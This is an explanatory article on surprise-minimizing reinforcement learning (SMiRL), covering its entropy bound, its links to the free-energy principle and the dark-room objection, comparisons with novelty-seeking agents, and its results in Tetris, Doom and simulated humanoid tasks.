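# Surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning agents and what they show about prediction-driven behavior

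## Surprise, entropy and the dark room objection

Surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning trains artificial agents with a reward that measures only how predictable their experience is. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) named the method in *SMiRL* and tested it on video games and simulated robots. In Tetris, where falling blocks pile up unless the player completes rows, the agent learned near-perfect play without any reward for clearing rows or staying alive. One might instead expect such an agent to do nothing, since an unchanging scene is the easiest thing to predict.

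Part of the explanation is that the game keeps adding blocks whatever the agent does, and a neglected board fills with arrangements the agent has not seen before. Berseth and colleagues call this kind of environment unstable, meaning that varied events keep happening unless the agent acts to prevent them. In a static environment, an agent can collect the same reward by staying where it is. Whether a reward for predictability produces skill or idleness therefore depends on the environment as much as on the reward.

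### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the environment is in some state, which in Tetris is the arrangement of blocks on the board. The agent takes an action, such as placing the next block in a particular column, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game. In many tasks the agent observes only part of the state, like a player who sees one room of a maze.

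Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, formally state the usual objective as finding the policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum includes future steps, a policy can score well even if it gives up reward at first. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot standing outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states, but the view from inside varies much less than the view from outside, so over a long enough episode the robot gets more total reward by building it.

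Most rewards come from a task, such as points in a game or a signal for reaching a maze's exit. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience or model instead. The term comes from psychology, where it refers to the tendency of intelligent creatures to explore and learn without any particular external reward (Kiefer, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*). Engineers can use an intrinsic reward alone or add it to the task reward with some weight. Rewards for predictable experience and their opposite, rewards for novelty, are both intrinsic.

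### Measuring surprise

In information theory, the surprise of an observation x is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability a model assigned to x before it was observed. Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

When a model assigns the correct probability of 0.5 to each side of a fair coin, every flip carries 1 bit of surprise. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time and the model's probabilities match, heads carries about 0.01 bits and tails about 6.64. Tails are rare, so the average surprise is only about 0.08 bits per flip. This average, taken under the true distribution, is the entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x). Entropy is low when probability is concentrated on a few outcomes and high when it is spread over many.

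A wrong model raises average surprise. Someone who thinks the 99-to-1 coin is fair gets 1 bit of surprise on every flip, although the coin's entropy is only 0.08 bits. In general, average surprise under a model is never lower than the true entropy, and the two are equal only when the model is accurate. Berseth and colleagues rely on this inequality. Their agent's reward is the negative of its surprise, so increasing the reward lowers an upper bound on the entropy of the agent's states.

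There are thus two ways to reduce surprise. One is to improve the model, which stops helping once the model is accurate, since no amount of study will bring the average surprise of a fair coin flip below 1 bit. The other is to change what happens, such as by swapping the fair coin for the lopsided one. A learner that only watches can only do the first, while one that acts may be able to do both.

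### The free-energy principle and the dark room

The idea that living things keep surprise low comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free-energy principle Berseth and colleagues name as an inspiration. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) starts from the premise that an organism can exist only within a limited range of states, as a fish must stay in water. A surviving animal therefore spends most of its time in a small part of all the conditions it could be in, so its distribution over states has low entropy. Since entropy is the long-run average of surprise, staying alive goes together with avoiding surprising states.

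An organism cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden cause that could have produced its sensations. It can calculate free energy, which in this theory is a statistical quantity distinct from the free energy of physics and is never smaller than surprise. Reducing free energy therefore lowers the upper limit on surprise. The organism can reduce free energy through perception, by revising its estimate of what is causing its sensations, or through action, by bringing about the sensations it predicts. Friston and his co-authors showed that an agent built this way could solve the mountain-car problem, a standard benchmark in control, without a reward signal.

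One objection to the theory is that if organisms minimize surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, who report that friends and colleagues invariably raised this objection on first hearing the theory, reply that the strategy works only for a while, as when we go to bed. An animal eventually becomes dehydrated or its blood sugar drops, and there is nowhere it can rest undisturbed indefinitely.

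*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), written as a dialogue, contains the reply that has since become standard. Surprise depends on an animal's model as well as its sensations, and evolution and learning have given most animals models that predict food, water and a varied scene. Under such a model, being in a dark room is improbable and therefore surprising, even if the sensations there are monotonous. Cave-dwelling species have models that fit the dark, so they stay in it.

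The coins show that the reply is mathematically sound. A coin that always lands tails has zero entropy, but a model that always gives heads a 99% probability incurs 6.64 bits of surprise at every flip. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) make the same distinction between the entropy of states and their average surprise given a model, and they regard the dark room problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

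Much then depends on where the model comes from. Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 dialogue, posed a dilemma. If we may assign an animal whatever expectations fit its behavior, the claim that animals minimize surprise is true by definition. If the probabilities are the frequencies of past sensations, the claim has content but implies that the animal would go to the dark room. Friston accepted the tautology and compared it to the one in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. Clark, the philosopher of the three, thought the principle was compatible with so many ways of life that it might not explain much about any particular one, including the human one.

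Critics such as Sun and Firestone (2020) have since pointed to dancing, rollercoasters, charity and poetry, and to people who enter unpredictable situations for the thrill. Defenders answer that organisms minimize surprise over the long run and will accept more of it in the short run. Lundh (2026) finds this persuasive in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook on the theory, and repeats an example from Friston's circle that people entering a dark room first turn on the light, which reveals what is in it. The defense accounts well for exploration that ends in knowledge, but it is less clear what long-run uncertainty a person removes by riding the same rollercoaster a second time.

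For anyone building an agent, the built-in expectations matter more. Defenders of the theory describe them as a kind of optimism. Sun and Firestone summarize this position in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, writing that agents predict full bellies and adequate hydration, and act to make the predictions come true. In computer models, somebody has to specify those predictions. Kiefer observes that the distribution of preferred outcomes in such models works in practice much like a hand-made reward function. The standard reply to the dark room objection explains why the animal leaves the room by including its needs among its expectations from the start.

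The Tetris agent has no built-in expectations about food or scenery. Its model estimates how probable each state is, based only on the states it has already visited in the current episode. This puts it on the second branch of Thornton's dilemma, and in a static world the dark room objection would apply to it in full. The explanation for why it escapes the objection in Tetris is closer to the 2009 answer, since the blocks keep falling and the agent has no dark room to stay in.

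### Agents that seek novelty

Most research on intrinsic rewards has instead rewarded agents for surprise, because an agent whose only reward lies at the far end of a maze may never reach it and so have nothing to learn from. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this approach to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. In the first, the agent has a world model, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the agent's reward is the model's prediction error. As the model learns a region, its error there falls, and the policy shifts toward places the model predicts badly.

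In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with surprise as the only reward. They measured surprise as the negative log probability of an encoded version of the next observation. With one way of encoding the screen, the agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games. With another, it got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues suspect that these results are partly due to game designers, who arrange new scenes in an order that leads players forward.

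The agents also learned to avoid dying, although the researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. In Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, losing the last life restores the original wall, which the model already predicts well, so dying earned the agent little reward for surprise. The Tetris agent had the opposite reward but also learned to stay alive, because losing brought unfamiliar boards. You therefore can't tell from survival alone which of the two rewards an agent had.

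Novelty rewards have their own failure, the noisy television problem. If the environment contains a screen showing random static, no model can learn to predict the next frame, so the prediction error never falls and the agent keeps collecting reward for watching. More generally, Burda and colleagues note that even with a perfect model, the expected reward for a random transition equals its entropy, so the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. If a button switched the television to one of 32 equally likely channels, each press would give the agent 5 bits of reward, no matter how many times it had pressed the button before.

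They then built the thought experiment by placing a television in a nine-room maze with a reward at the far end and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs the agent sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. More recent agents still show the effect. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that has a novelty bonus with one that learns to reach specified goals. The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

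The usual diagnosis is that raw prediction error mixes error from lack of data, which shrinks as the agent gathers more, with error from randomness in the world, which never shrinks. Schmidhuber's second proposal of 1991 was to reward the agent for how much the error falls after the model learns from a transition. For pure noise, that fall is zero on average. Hou and colleagues develop this approach by training a second network to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest update, and they report better exploration than earlier methods in a 3D maze. Bhaskara and Wang train a network to estimate the error that will remain when learning is complete, and reward only the error above that estimate. Their evidence comes from a deliberately small grid world. In 2025, Hou and colleagues still called robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem.

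Minimizing raw surprise leads an agent toward whatever is already quiet, such as a dark room, while maximizing it leads toward whatever is random, such as a noisy television. An agent rewarded for learning progress soon gets no reward in a dark room, because it has nothing left to learn there, and it gets none from static, which it can never learn to predict. Unstable environments change which objective requires the agent to act. When events keep happening on their own, a novelty-seeking agent can collect its reward by watching them, as Berseth and colleagues note, while a surprise-minimizing agent has to intervene.

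### Three situations that involve prediction

All the surprise-minimizing agents described so far are rewarded for predictable experience, and their actions affect the world they have to predict. They can increase their reward by learning to predict the world better or by making it more predictable, and training strengthens whichever behavior increases the reward.

Unlike an agent that acts on its environment, a language model in its first phase of training cannot change the data it predicts. Training adjusts its parameters to give higher probability to text that people have already written, so its average surprise can fall only if its predictions improve. Low prediction error in this phase is therefore not evidence of an incentive to simplify the world.

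Some predictions, however, influence what they predict. For example, a published forecast of a bank run may lead depositors to withdraw their money. Researchers call this performative prediction. It can happen even if the forecaster isn't rewarded for seeking predictable situations and does nothing but forecast. Whether training favors self-fulfilling forecasts depends on whether the learner gets credit for their effect on the outcome.

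## How the SMiRL agent is rewarded and trained

The SMiRL agent, which learned Tetris without a score, learns a policy and a density model. The density model is a running estimate of how probable each state is, and it produces the reward. Berseth and colleagues presented the final version of the method in a talk at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2021.

### The training loop

Each episode starts with a density model that has no data. After each action, the training program looks up the probability that the density model gives the new state, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of that probability:

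r(sₜ) = log p(sₜ | θₜ₋₁)

Here θₜ₋₁ stands for the model's parameters before the new state arrived, so the model scores the state before being fitted to it. The program then adds the state to the episode's data and refits the model, which makes that state more probable and the others less so, before the agent acts again.

The policy learns more slowly than the density model. The program stores the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use this record to favor actions that led to high total reward. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) trained a SMiRL agent for comparison with others using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each available action. When an episode ends, the program empties the density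 model but keeps the policy. Each episode therefore trains the policy on the same problem, which is to start with nothing familiar and spend as much of the episode as possible in familiar states.

### A shelter in changeable weather

Some made-up numbers show how this reward can favor building a shelter. As an illustration, suppose an agent can meet five states: sun, rain, wind or fog outdoors, and a single indoor state that never varies. The density model gives each state the probability

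(times seen so far + 1) / (steps so far + 5).

The added 1 keeps an unseen state from having probability zero, which would make its reward minus infinity. At the first step, every state has probability 1/5 and a reward of ln(1/5) = −1.61 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

An agent that stays outdoors sees sun, rain, wind and fog in a repeating cycle, so after ten steps it has seen them 3, 3, 2 and 2 times. A second agent spends two steps building a shelter, under two different weathers, and the remaining steps inside it. A third starts in a finished room and never leaves.

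| Total reward | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying outdoors | −5.35 | −8.93 | −17.04 |
| Building, then staying in | −5.35 | −7.83 | −11.41 |
| Starting indoors and staying | −3.56 | −4.84 | −6.91 |

The shelter helps only if the episode is long enough for the agent to get used to it. The builder does much better than the agent outdoors over ten steps, but gains nothing over three. Its first step indoors is as unfamiliar as a new kind of weather and gets a reward of ln(1/7) = −1.95, while its eighth gets ln(8/14) = −0.56.

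Going inside can also lower the agent's reward at first. If one of the first two weathers had returned at the third step, the agent would have earned ln(2/7) = −1.25 outdoors. When all four weathers are equally likely, staying out at that step earns −1.60 on average, more than the −1.95 for going in. An agent trained only on its next reward would therefore never use the shelter.

The finished room scores 4.5 higher than the shelter because the agent is rewarded for being somewhere familiar, and building adds no reward of its own. If a quiet room already exists nearby, the best policy is to go there and stay, as the dark room objection predicts.

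The totals also show why the fixed-length episodes used by Berseth and colleagues matter. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every step in this example lowers the agent's score. An agent that could end its episode after three steps outdoors would score −5.35, which is better than the score for ten steps in the quiet room, and it would do better still by stopping sooner.

### How the reward relates to entropy

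SMiRL uses surprise as a substitute for entropy. Let dₜ be the distribution of states that a policy produces at step t. Berseth and colleagues want to lower the entropy of these distributions summed over the episode, and they bound it from above:

Σ H(sₜ) = −Σ E[log dₜ(sₜ)] ≤ −Σ E[log p(sₜ | θₜ₋₁)]

The right-hand side is the expected total surprise, which equals the expected total reward with its sign reversed. The program calculates the reward from the density model's probability, which it can always look up. It cannot use dₜ because that would require data on how often the current policy reaches every state across all possible episodes.

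At each step, the gap between the two sides is the average of log dₜ(sₜ) − log p(sₜ | θₜ₋₁), which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As with the coin flips, the gap is zero only when the model is accurate, which here means that the density model gives every state the same probability as the policy has of reaching it.

The agent in the finished room has zero entropy because its state never varies, but its total surprise is 6.91. The whole gap comes from the model, which starts with no data and needs time to concentrate its probability on the room. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), which uses SMiRL as an extra reward, calls this objective exactly equivalent to learning the policy with the lowest entropy. The inequality supports only a weaker claim, because a policy can also raise its reward by choosing states that the model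 happens to fit well.

The inequality treats the model at each step as given, but SMiRL's model depends on what has already happened in the episode. Suppose every episode draws one of the four weathers at random and keeps it for all ten steps. Across episodes, the weather at each step has an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39, for a total of 13.86 over the ten steps. The total surprise is only 6.91, because the model soon learns which weather the episode has. The expected total surprise is always an upper bound on the entropy of the whole sequence of states, which here is 1.39 because a single draw settles all ten steps. In this example, the agent's reward for a steady episode is not reduced if the next episode has different weather.

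Even predictable changes can lower a SMiRL agent's reward, because its density model ignores the order of states. In the table, the outdoor weather followed a fixed cycle, but the agent was still penalized between 1.47 and 1.79 per step after the cycle began to repeat. Similarly, an agent watching a lighthouse flash every ten seconds would earn more if the light went out. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) makes the related point that SMiRL measures surprise against a distribution of states, whereas the curiosity method ICM measures it against a model of how one state leads to the next.

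### What the policy needs to see

Because the density model keeps changing, so does the reward for any given state. In the illustration, the same room earns −1.95 at the builder's third step and −0.56 at its tenth. A policy that receives only the room as input cannot tell these situations apart, and the learning algorithm has to fit a non-stationary reward, one that changes for no visible reason. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) gives the example of an environment whose rewards differ between odd and even steps. The best policy has to alternate, but a policy that chooses by the current state alone can do so only if the state shows whether the step is odd or even.

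Berseth and colleagues solve the problem by giving the policy the density model's parameters θₜ and the time step t as well as the state sₜ. For any next state, the reward and the model's update are then fixed functions of the policy's input, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can train the policy.

The time step is necessary because the parameters alone don't show how quickly they will change. Suppose an agent has spent half its time indoors. After 2 steps, one more step indoors raises that share from 0.5 to 0.67. After 200 steps, one more step indoors raises it only to 0.502.

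With this information, an agent can learn to act now so that later states become familiar. Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, write the expected surprise of taking action a in the augmented state x as

Q(x, a) = E[−ln p(o | θ) + γ min Q(x′, a′)].

The first term is the surprise of an observation o under the current density model. The second is the discounted future surprise, assuming the agent takes the best action a′ in the next augmented state x′. Because x′ includes the updated parameters, the second term accounts for how the agent's action changed the density model. After two steps of building, the total undiscounted surprise over the rest of the ten-step episode is 8.01 if the agent goes indoors and 13.64 if it stays outdoors. The whole difference comes from steps after the first one indoors.

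According to Berseth, the agent can raise its reward by visiting states that are already familiar or by visiting states that change the density model so that later ones become familiar. He attributes the complex behavior to changing the model. A policy that cannot see the model's parameters may still learn a fixed routine for changing it, but it cannot adapt that routine to what has become familiar in the current episode.

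Some of the evidence for showing agents the density model's statistics comes from agents that seek novelty. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested several exploration rewards, including SMiRL's reward with its sign reversed. Agents with the reversed reward covered more of a maze when they could see the model's mean and variance. In another test, agents with a bonus for rarely visited states needed 75 coordinated actions to reach a goal. Three learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only when the policy could see the visit counts, even though one had a memory and could in principle have learned to count visits itself. An agent that minimizes surprise faces the same problem of a shifting reward, but these tests do not show how much it would gain from seeing the statistics.

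Another way to keep the reward stationary is to stop updating it for a while. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) does this with a different intrinsic reward. It freezes everything that defines the reward for a window of time and updates it between windows. In SMiRL, this would remove part of the incentive to build, because nothing the agent did during a window could make its later states in that window more familiar.

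### Density models for games, robots and images

Counting whole states works for five kinds of surroundings but not for a Tetris board, which has far too many possible arrangements. Berseth and colleagues use simpler models that treat each feature independently. For Tetris, the model records the fraction θᵢ of earlier steps at which each cell was full, and the reward is

r = Σ [sᵢ ln θᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) ln(1 − θᵢ)],

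where sᵢ is 1 if cell i is full and 0 if it is empty. A cell that has been full 10% of the time costs the agent 0.11 when it is empty and 2.30 when it is full.

These fractions describe the average board so far. Hugessen and colleagues pass the current board through one neural network and the average board through another, then combine the outputs to estimate the value of each action. According to Berseth, as a game of Tetris goes on, blocks become likely only in the bottom row of the average board. Letting the pile grow then lowers the agent's reward, which the agent can avoid by clearing rows.

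For continuous quantities, such as a robot's joint angles, the model fits a Gaussian to each number, using the mean and variance of its earlier values. A Gaussian gives a probability density, which can be greater than 1, so these rewards can be positive. If a number had never changed, its variance would be zero and its density infinite, so an implementation must set a minimum variance.

Models that treat features as independent need little data, but they cannot represent relationships between features. Suppose two cells are always both full or both empty, each half the time. The true entropy is 1 bit, but a model that treats the cells as independent gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4 and records 2 bits of surprise. The agent therefore receives a lower reward than it would if the model could represent the relationship between the cells.

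When states are images, Berseth and colleagues can first compress each one with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One network turns the image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the other rebuilds the image from the code. The density model is then a Gaussian over the codes. They train the autoencoder across episodes because it needs more data than a single episode provides, but they fit the Gaussian only to the codes from the current episode.

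Emptying the density model at the start of each episode makes familiarity temporary. Even if the agent has spent a thousand earlier episodes in a room, its first visit in a new episode earns no more reward than a visit to somewhere it has never been. The policy can still have learned the quickest way to the room. Without the reset, a long-trained agent's density model would hold so much old data that one episode would hardly change it, and a new shelter would take a very long time to become familiar.

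### SMiRL and active inference

Active inference, the method for building agents that comes from Friston's free-energy principle, also involves minimizing surprise, but it usually measures surprise against a set of preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes the standard design, in which the designer specifies a preference distribution that assigns high probability to the states the agent should reach. The agent scores each plan by how closely the resulting states would match the preferred ones and by how much information the plan would provide.

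Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, tested how much the preferences contribute by removing them. Their agent crossed a small frozen lake with a goal and a hole, scoring 100 for each trip that ended at the goal. With a preference for the goal, it averaged 99.9 when the goal stayed in one place. Without preferences, it averaged 50, because falling into the hole revealed as much about the lake as reaching the goal did.

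In SMiRL, a density model learned from the agent's own experience takes the place of active inference's preference distribution, so the agent has no fixed preferred states. It also gets no separate reward for gaining information. In the weather illustration, after eight steps of rain, another step of rain earns ln(9/13) = −0.37, while a first step indoors earns ln(1/13) = −2.56. After eight steps indoors, the rewards are reversed. An active inference agent with a fixed preference for being indoors would prefer the room in both cases.

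Sajid, Ball and their co-authors point out that an agent matching a preference distribution spends time on outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whereas an agent maximizing reward stays in the most rewarding state. A SMiRL agent gets the highest immediate reward in whatever state its model currently rates most probable, and each visit raises that probability. The first part of an episode can therefore strongly influence the rest.

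Some active inference agents learn their preferences. The agent in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) begins with equal preferences for all states and strengthens those for the states it visits. It keeps these preferences from one episode to the next, though, and still gets credit for exploring. On a frozen lake that never changed, it settled into a small area. When the researchers kept rearranging the tiles, its preferences remained uncertain and it kept exploring. SMiRL therefore differs more from active inference agents with fixed preferences than from those that learn them.

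### Choosing what counts as a state

The same reward formula can produce different behavior depending on which features the designer includes in the state. Suppose the designer adds a clock reading to the state in the weather illustration. No state then occurs twice, so a model that counts whole states gives the agent the same reward whatever it does, and the agent has no reason to build a room. It also has no reason to build one if the designer scores only the ground under its feet and the ground outdoors looks the same in all weather, because staying outside then earns as much reward as staying in a room.

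With images, the choice of model affects the reward in less obvious ways. A model that treats pixels independently adds up the surprise of each one, so a lighting change across the whole screen can count for more than a small fireball about to hit the agent. An autoencoder changes this weighting because the reward then depends on which details its codes preserve.

Researchers can also change how they measure surprise. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares mice with reinforcement learning agents, the researchers added a SMiRL reward to an existing agent to try to make it more cautious around a predator. They approximated surprise with a squared error computed on the agent's compressed representation of the world. This error reacts strongly to abrupt events. Their main goal was for the agent to learn to wait at the entrance, but it did not. They attribute this to SMiRL penalizing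 surprise across all transitions. However, the result is weak evidence about the original method, because the error responds to sudden change rather than unfamiliarity. A predator that stays in view soon stops being a sudden change, even if it is still unfamiliar, and rain after a long dry spell is a sudden change even if the agent has seen plenty of rain.

Ovalle and Lucas used Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes as the screen scrolls past. They argued that in such a fast-changing game, an agent would have difficulty staying alive by looking for regularities in everything it observes. They therefore reduced the scored state to a single number, which was 1 while the agent was still in the game and 0 when it was not. The policy still received the positions of the bird and the pipes.

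The reward did not define 1 as the better value, but an untrained bird survives for roughly 19 to 62 steps, which fills the density model with ones and makes a crash surprising. As the agent learned to control the bird, it survived longer and the value 1 became even more familiar. Still, the designer supplied much of the goal by choosing this signal, and Ovalle and Lucas acknowledge that there is no settled way to decide what an artificial agent should monitor about itself. The result also depended on how the episodes began, since the same reward would have favored staying out of the game if the data had started with a long run of zeros.

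## What SMiRL agents learned to do in games and simulated robots

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in video games and on a simulated humanoid robot. The agent learned the games by deep Q-learning and the robot tasks by trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a method that limits how far any one update can change the policy. Because training involves chance, they repeated the experiments with different random seeds, using five for each game and three for each robot task in an early version of their paper.

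The SMiRL paper compares its agents with two novelty-seeking agents trained in the same environments. One used ICM, a curiosity method that rewards errors in predicting the next state. The other used random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copy is usually least accurate on observations the agent has rarely had, and RND rewards the agent for reaching them. In the games, another agent trained on the true task reward provided a benchmark for good play.

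### Tetris without a score

The Tetris board had four columns and ten rows, and each piece covered three squares. At every step the agent saw the board and the next piece, then chose a column and one of four orientations. It got no points for completing rows and no penalty for letting the pile reach the top. Berseth reports that after 2,000 epochs of training it no longer let the pile reach the top, matching the agent trained on the true reward.

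The Tetris board holds only 40 squares, so an agent can't survive for long without clearing rows. In Berseth and colleagues' set-up, an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and 100 pieces cover 300 squares. An agent that gets through all 100 pieces has therefore cleared at least 65 rows. SMiRL's reward also encourages clearing rows. If nine cells have each been full 10% of the time, filling them with three carelessly placed pieces lowers the agent's reward at the next step by about 20 nats compared with leaving them empty.

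The ICM and RND agents built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their game scores fell as training went on. A novelty reward had kept Burda and colleagues' agent alive in Breakout, but in Tetris, unfamiliar boards appear as the agent gets closer to losing. Seeking novelty therefore helps in games where playing well leads to unfamiliar states, while minimizing surprise helps in games where playing well keeps states predictable.

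### Fireballs in Doom

In TakeCover, a scenario in the first-person shooter Doom, enemies appear in the distance and throw fireballs, and the agent can only move left or right. The policy saw the last four frames in grayscale, while the density model used a single frame shrunk to 10 by 13 pixels, with a separate Gaussian for each pixel. Even with this coarse model, the agent learned to dodge and took almost as little damage as the agent trained on the true reward. The SMiRL agent did better still when the density model used an autoencoder's codes instead of pixels. ICM and RND again got worse over time.

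Berseth and colleagues found that SMiRL agents learned to end their episodes early when they could, as one would expect when every step adds to an agent's loss. The researchers therefore made the Doom player invulnerable during training, and in Tetris they emptied the board when the pile reached the top and let the episode continue. With those changes, the agent could not avoid what followed a mistake by ending the episode. It learned to avoid the sight of explosions and crowded boards, so its dodging is not good evidence of a will to survive.

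### A humanoid that avoids falling

The humanoid moves in a vertical plane, and its state consists of its joint angles and limb velocities. It counts as having fallen if any part other than its feet touches the ground, or if it drops 5 meters below its platform. Falling produces postures and speeds that are new to the episode, so it lowers the SMiRL reward without any explicit penalty.

In the cliff task, the robot starts at the edge in a random pose, moving forward at 1 meter per second. It learned to brace against the ground and stop, so it fell far less often. In the treadmill task, the belt carries the robot backward at the same speed. The robot learned to hop forward, which kept it on longer. In the hardest balancing task, the robot stands on a thin pedestal while random forces push its limbs and boxes of random size fly at it. A fixed pose does not work there, but the agent learned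 to stay up reliably.

These tasks differ in how much activity they demand. Once the robot on the cliff has stopped, nothing else disturbs it, so its best option is to hold still. It has in effect reached a dark room, though it needed some skill to get there. The treadmill and pedestal tasks disturb the robot continually, so the same reward keeps it active until the episode ends.

The novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, so they fell more often and in more ways. Still, a curiosity reward helped when combined with SMiRL. The SMiRL agent alone had difficulty finding a walking gait on the treadmill. When Berseth and colleagues added ICM's curiosity reward to SMiRL's, the gait improved and the robot stayed on longer. On the pedestal, adding ICM's reward sped up learning, but the final performance was similar.

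The two rewards can work together because the ICM reward shrinks as its model learns how the body works, while SMiRL's reward for familiar postures does not fade. So the robot can try odd movements early in training and settle into a steady gait later.

### The safe room in HauntedHouse

HauntedHouse is a small navigation game that tests whether the agent will put up with surprise now to have less of it later. Enemies chase the agent, which starts on the left of a map and sees only the area around it. The enemies cannot enter a room on the right, but to get there the agent has to go down hallways and through doors whose positions change each episode.

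The trained agent went to the room even though the way there is full of new sights. An agent that maximized only its next reward would not have set out. The trained agent's surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower once it was inside. This is the same pattern as in the shelter illustration, except that the agent searches for doors instead of building.

However, the agent found the room only when Berseth and colleagues added an exploration bonus, which rewarded it for visiting places it had rarely been. The surprise reward makes the safe room the best place to be, but an agent learning by trial and error has to reach the room at least once before its policy can reflect that. An untrained agent is unlikely to cross several hallways by chance, and SMiRL doesn't reward it for getting closer. HauntedHouse is therefore good evidence that the objective favors an early sacrifice, but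 also that a SMiRL agent may fail to find the behavior its reward ranks highest.

An agent that sees only part of the world can also lower its surprise by staying where it can't see anything moving, as a SMiRL agent did in a later test called TwoRoom.

### Measuring instability

Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable. They argued that most benchmarks are unrealistic because nothing happens in them unless the agent causes it. To try to measure this difference, they compared the entropy of the states that trained agents encountered with the entropy under random play, and reported a relative entropy gap for each environment. Random play serves as a baseline for disorder because an agent that presses buttons at random controls very little. A strongly negative gap means that the environment has a lot of disorder for a surprise-minimizing agent to remove, while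 a positive gap means that it stays fairly quiet until an agent seeks variety.

The gap was −43.4 in DefendTheLine, a second Doom scenario, and −10.4 in Tetris. Berzerk, an Atari game, was at the other end with +14.3. From these measurements, the researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. Assault, an Atari shooting game, was an exception, with a gap of −45.6, lower than that of any environment they had picked for the method.

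The RiverRaid result in the table is odd because the SMiRL agent ended up with higher entropy than random play did. This may be because the game scrolls, so a plane flown well reaches new scenery, while one flown at random soon crashes and keeps seeing the same stretch of river. The agent may also have failed to learn. Either way, training on the SMiRL reward does not guarantee low entropy.

The sign of an entropy gap is more informative than its size. In a second table, the gaps printed for three environments do not match the entropies beside them. Entropy also depends on how many numbers describe a state and how they are scaled, so the entropies for a Doom screen and a Tetris board are hard to compare.

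Even with a negative gap, removing disorder may not be the same as playing well. It is the same in Tetris, on the cliff and in front of the fireballs, because losing makes the screen or the body unfamiliar. But when a task requires travel, removing disorder works against playing well. In later tests by Hugessen and colleagues, a surprise-minimizer again solved Tetris but stood still in a maze and scored zero on the Atari game Freeway.

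A rerun by another group gave more mixed results. In 2026, Furutanpey and Dustdar trained SMiRL with 15 random seeds on Butterflies, a grid game in which the agent catches butterflies that move at random. The game should suit SMiRL, since every catch removes a source of random movement. The agent caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random walker and 4.11 for an agent trained on the task reward. SMiRL had learned a little, since policies that could not see the butterflies would average 2.45.

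The novelty-seeking RND agent caught 3.26 butterflies. This may be because a field with fewer butterflies is new to the agent. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe this effect in their own agent, whose novelty reward came mainly from using up the butterflies. An unstable environment therefore does not always favor the surprise-minimizing agent, and agents can learn the same skill from either reward.

Shorter training may partly explain SMiRL's weak result. Furutanpey and Dustdar trained each agent for 250,000 steps in Butterflies, while Hugessen and colleagues, who designed the game, trained theirs for 10 million. In the static maze, SMiRL almost never found the exit in the 2026 rerun, as expected. Neither rerun included Doom or the humanoid.

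### Adding the reward to a task

Most practical uses of SMiRL add its reward to a task reward:

r = r_task + α r_SMiRL

The weight α sets how much predictability counts. The reason to reward predictability is that many tasks have far more ways to go wrong than to go right. Berseth and colleagues point out that a car can crash in countless positions. A penalty for anything unfamiliar discourages all these crashes, so the designer doesn't have to list them.

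In DefendTheLine, enemies advance on the player, who can shoot them but has limited ammunition. The task reward is 1 for every step the player stays alive. The agent learned substantially faster when SMiRL's reward was added to the task reward than with the task reward alone or with an added bonus from ICM or RND.

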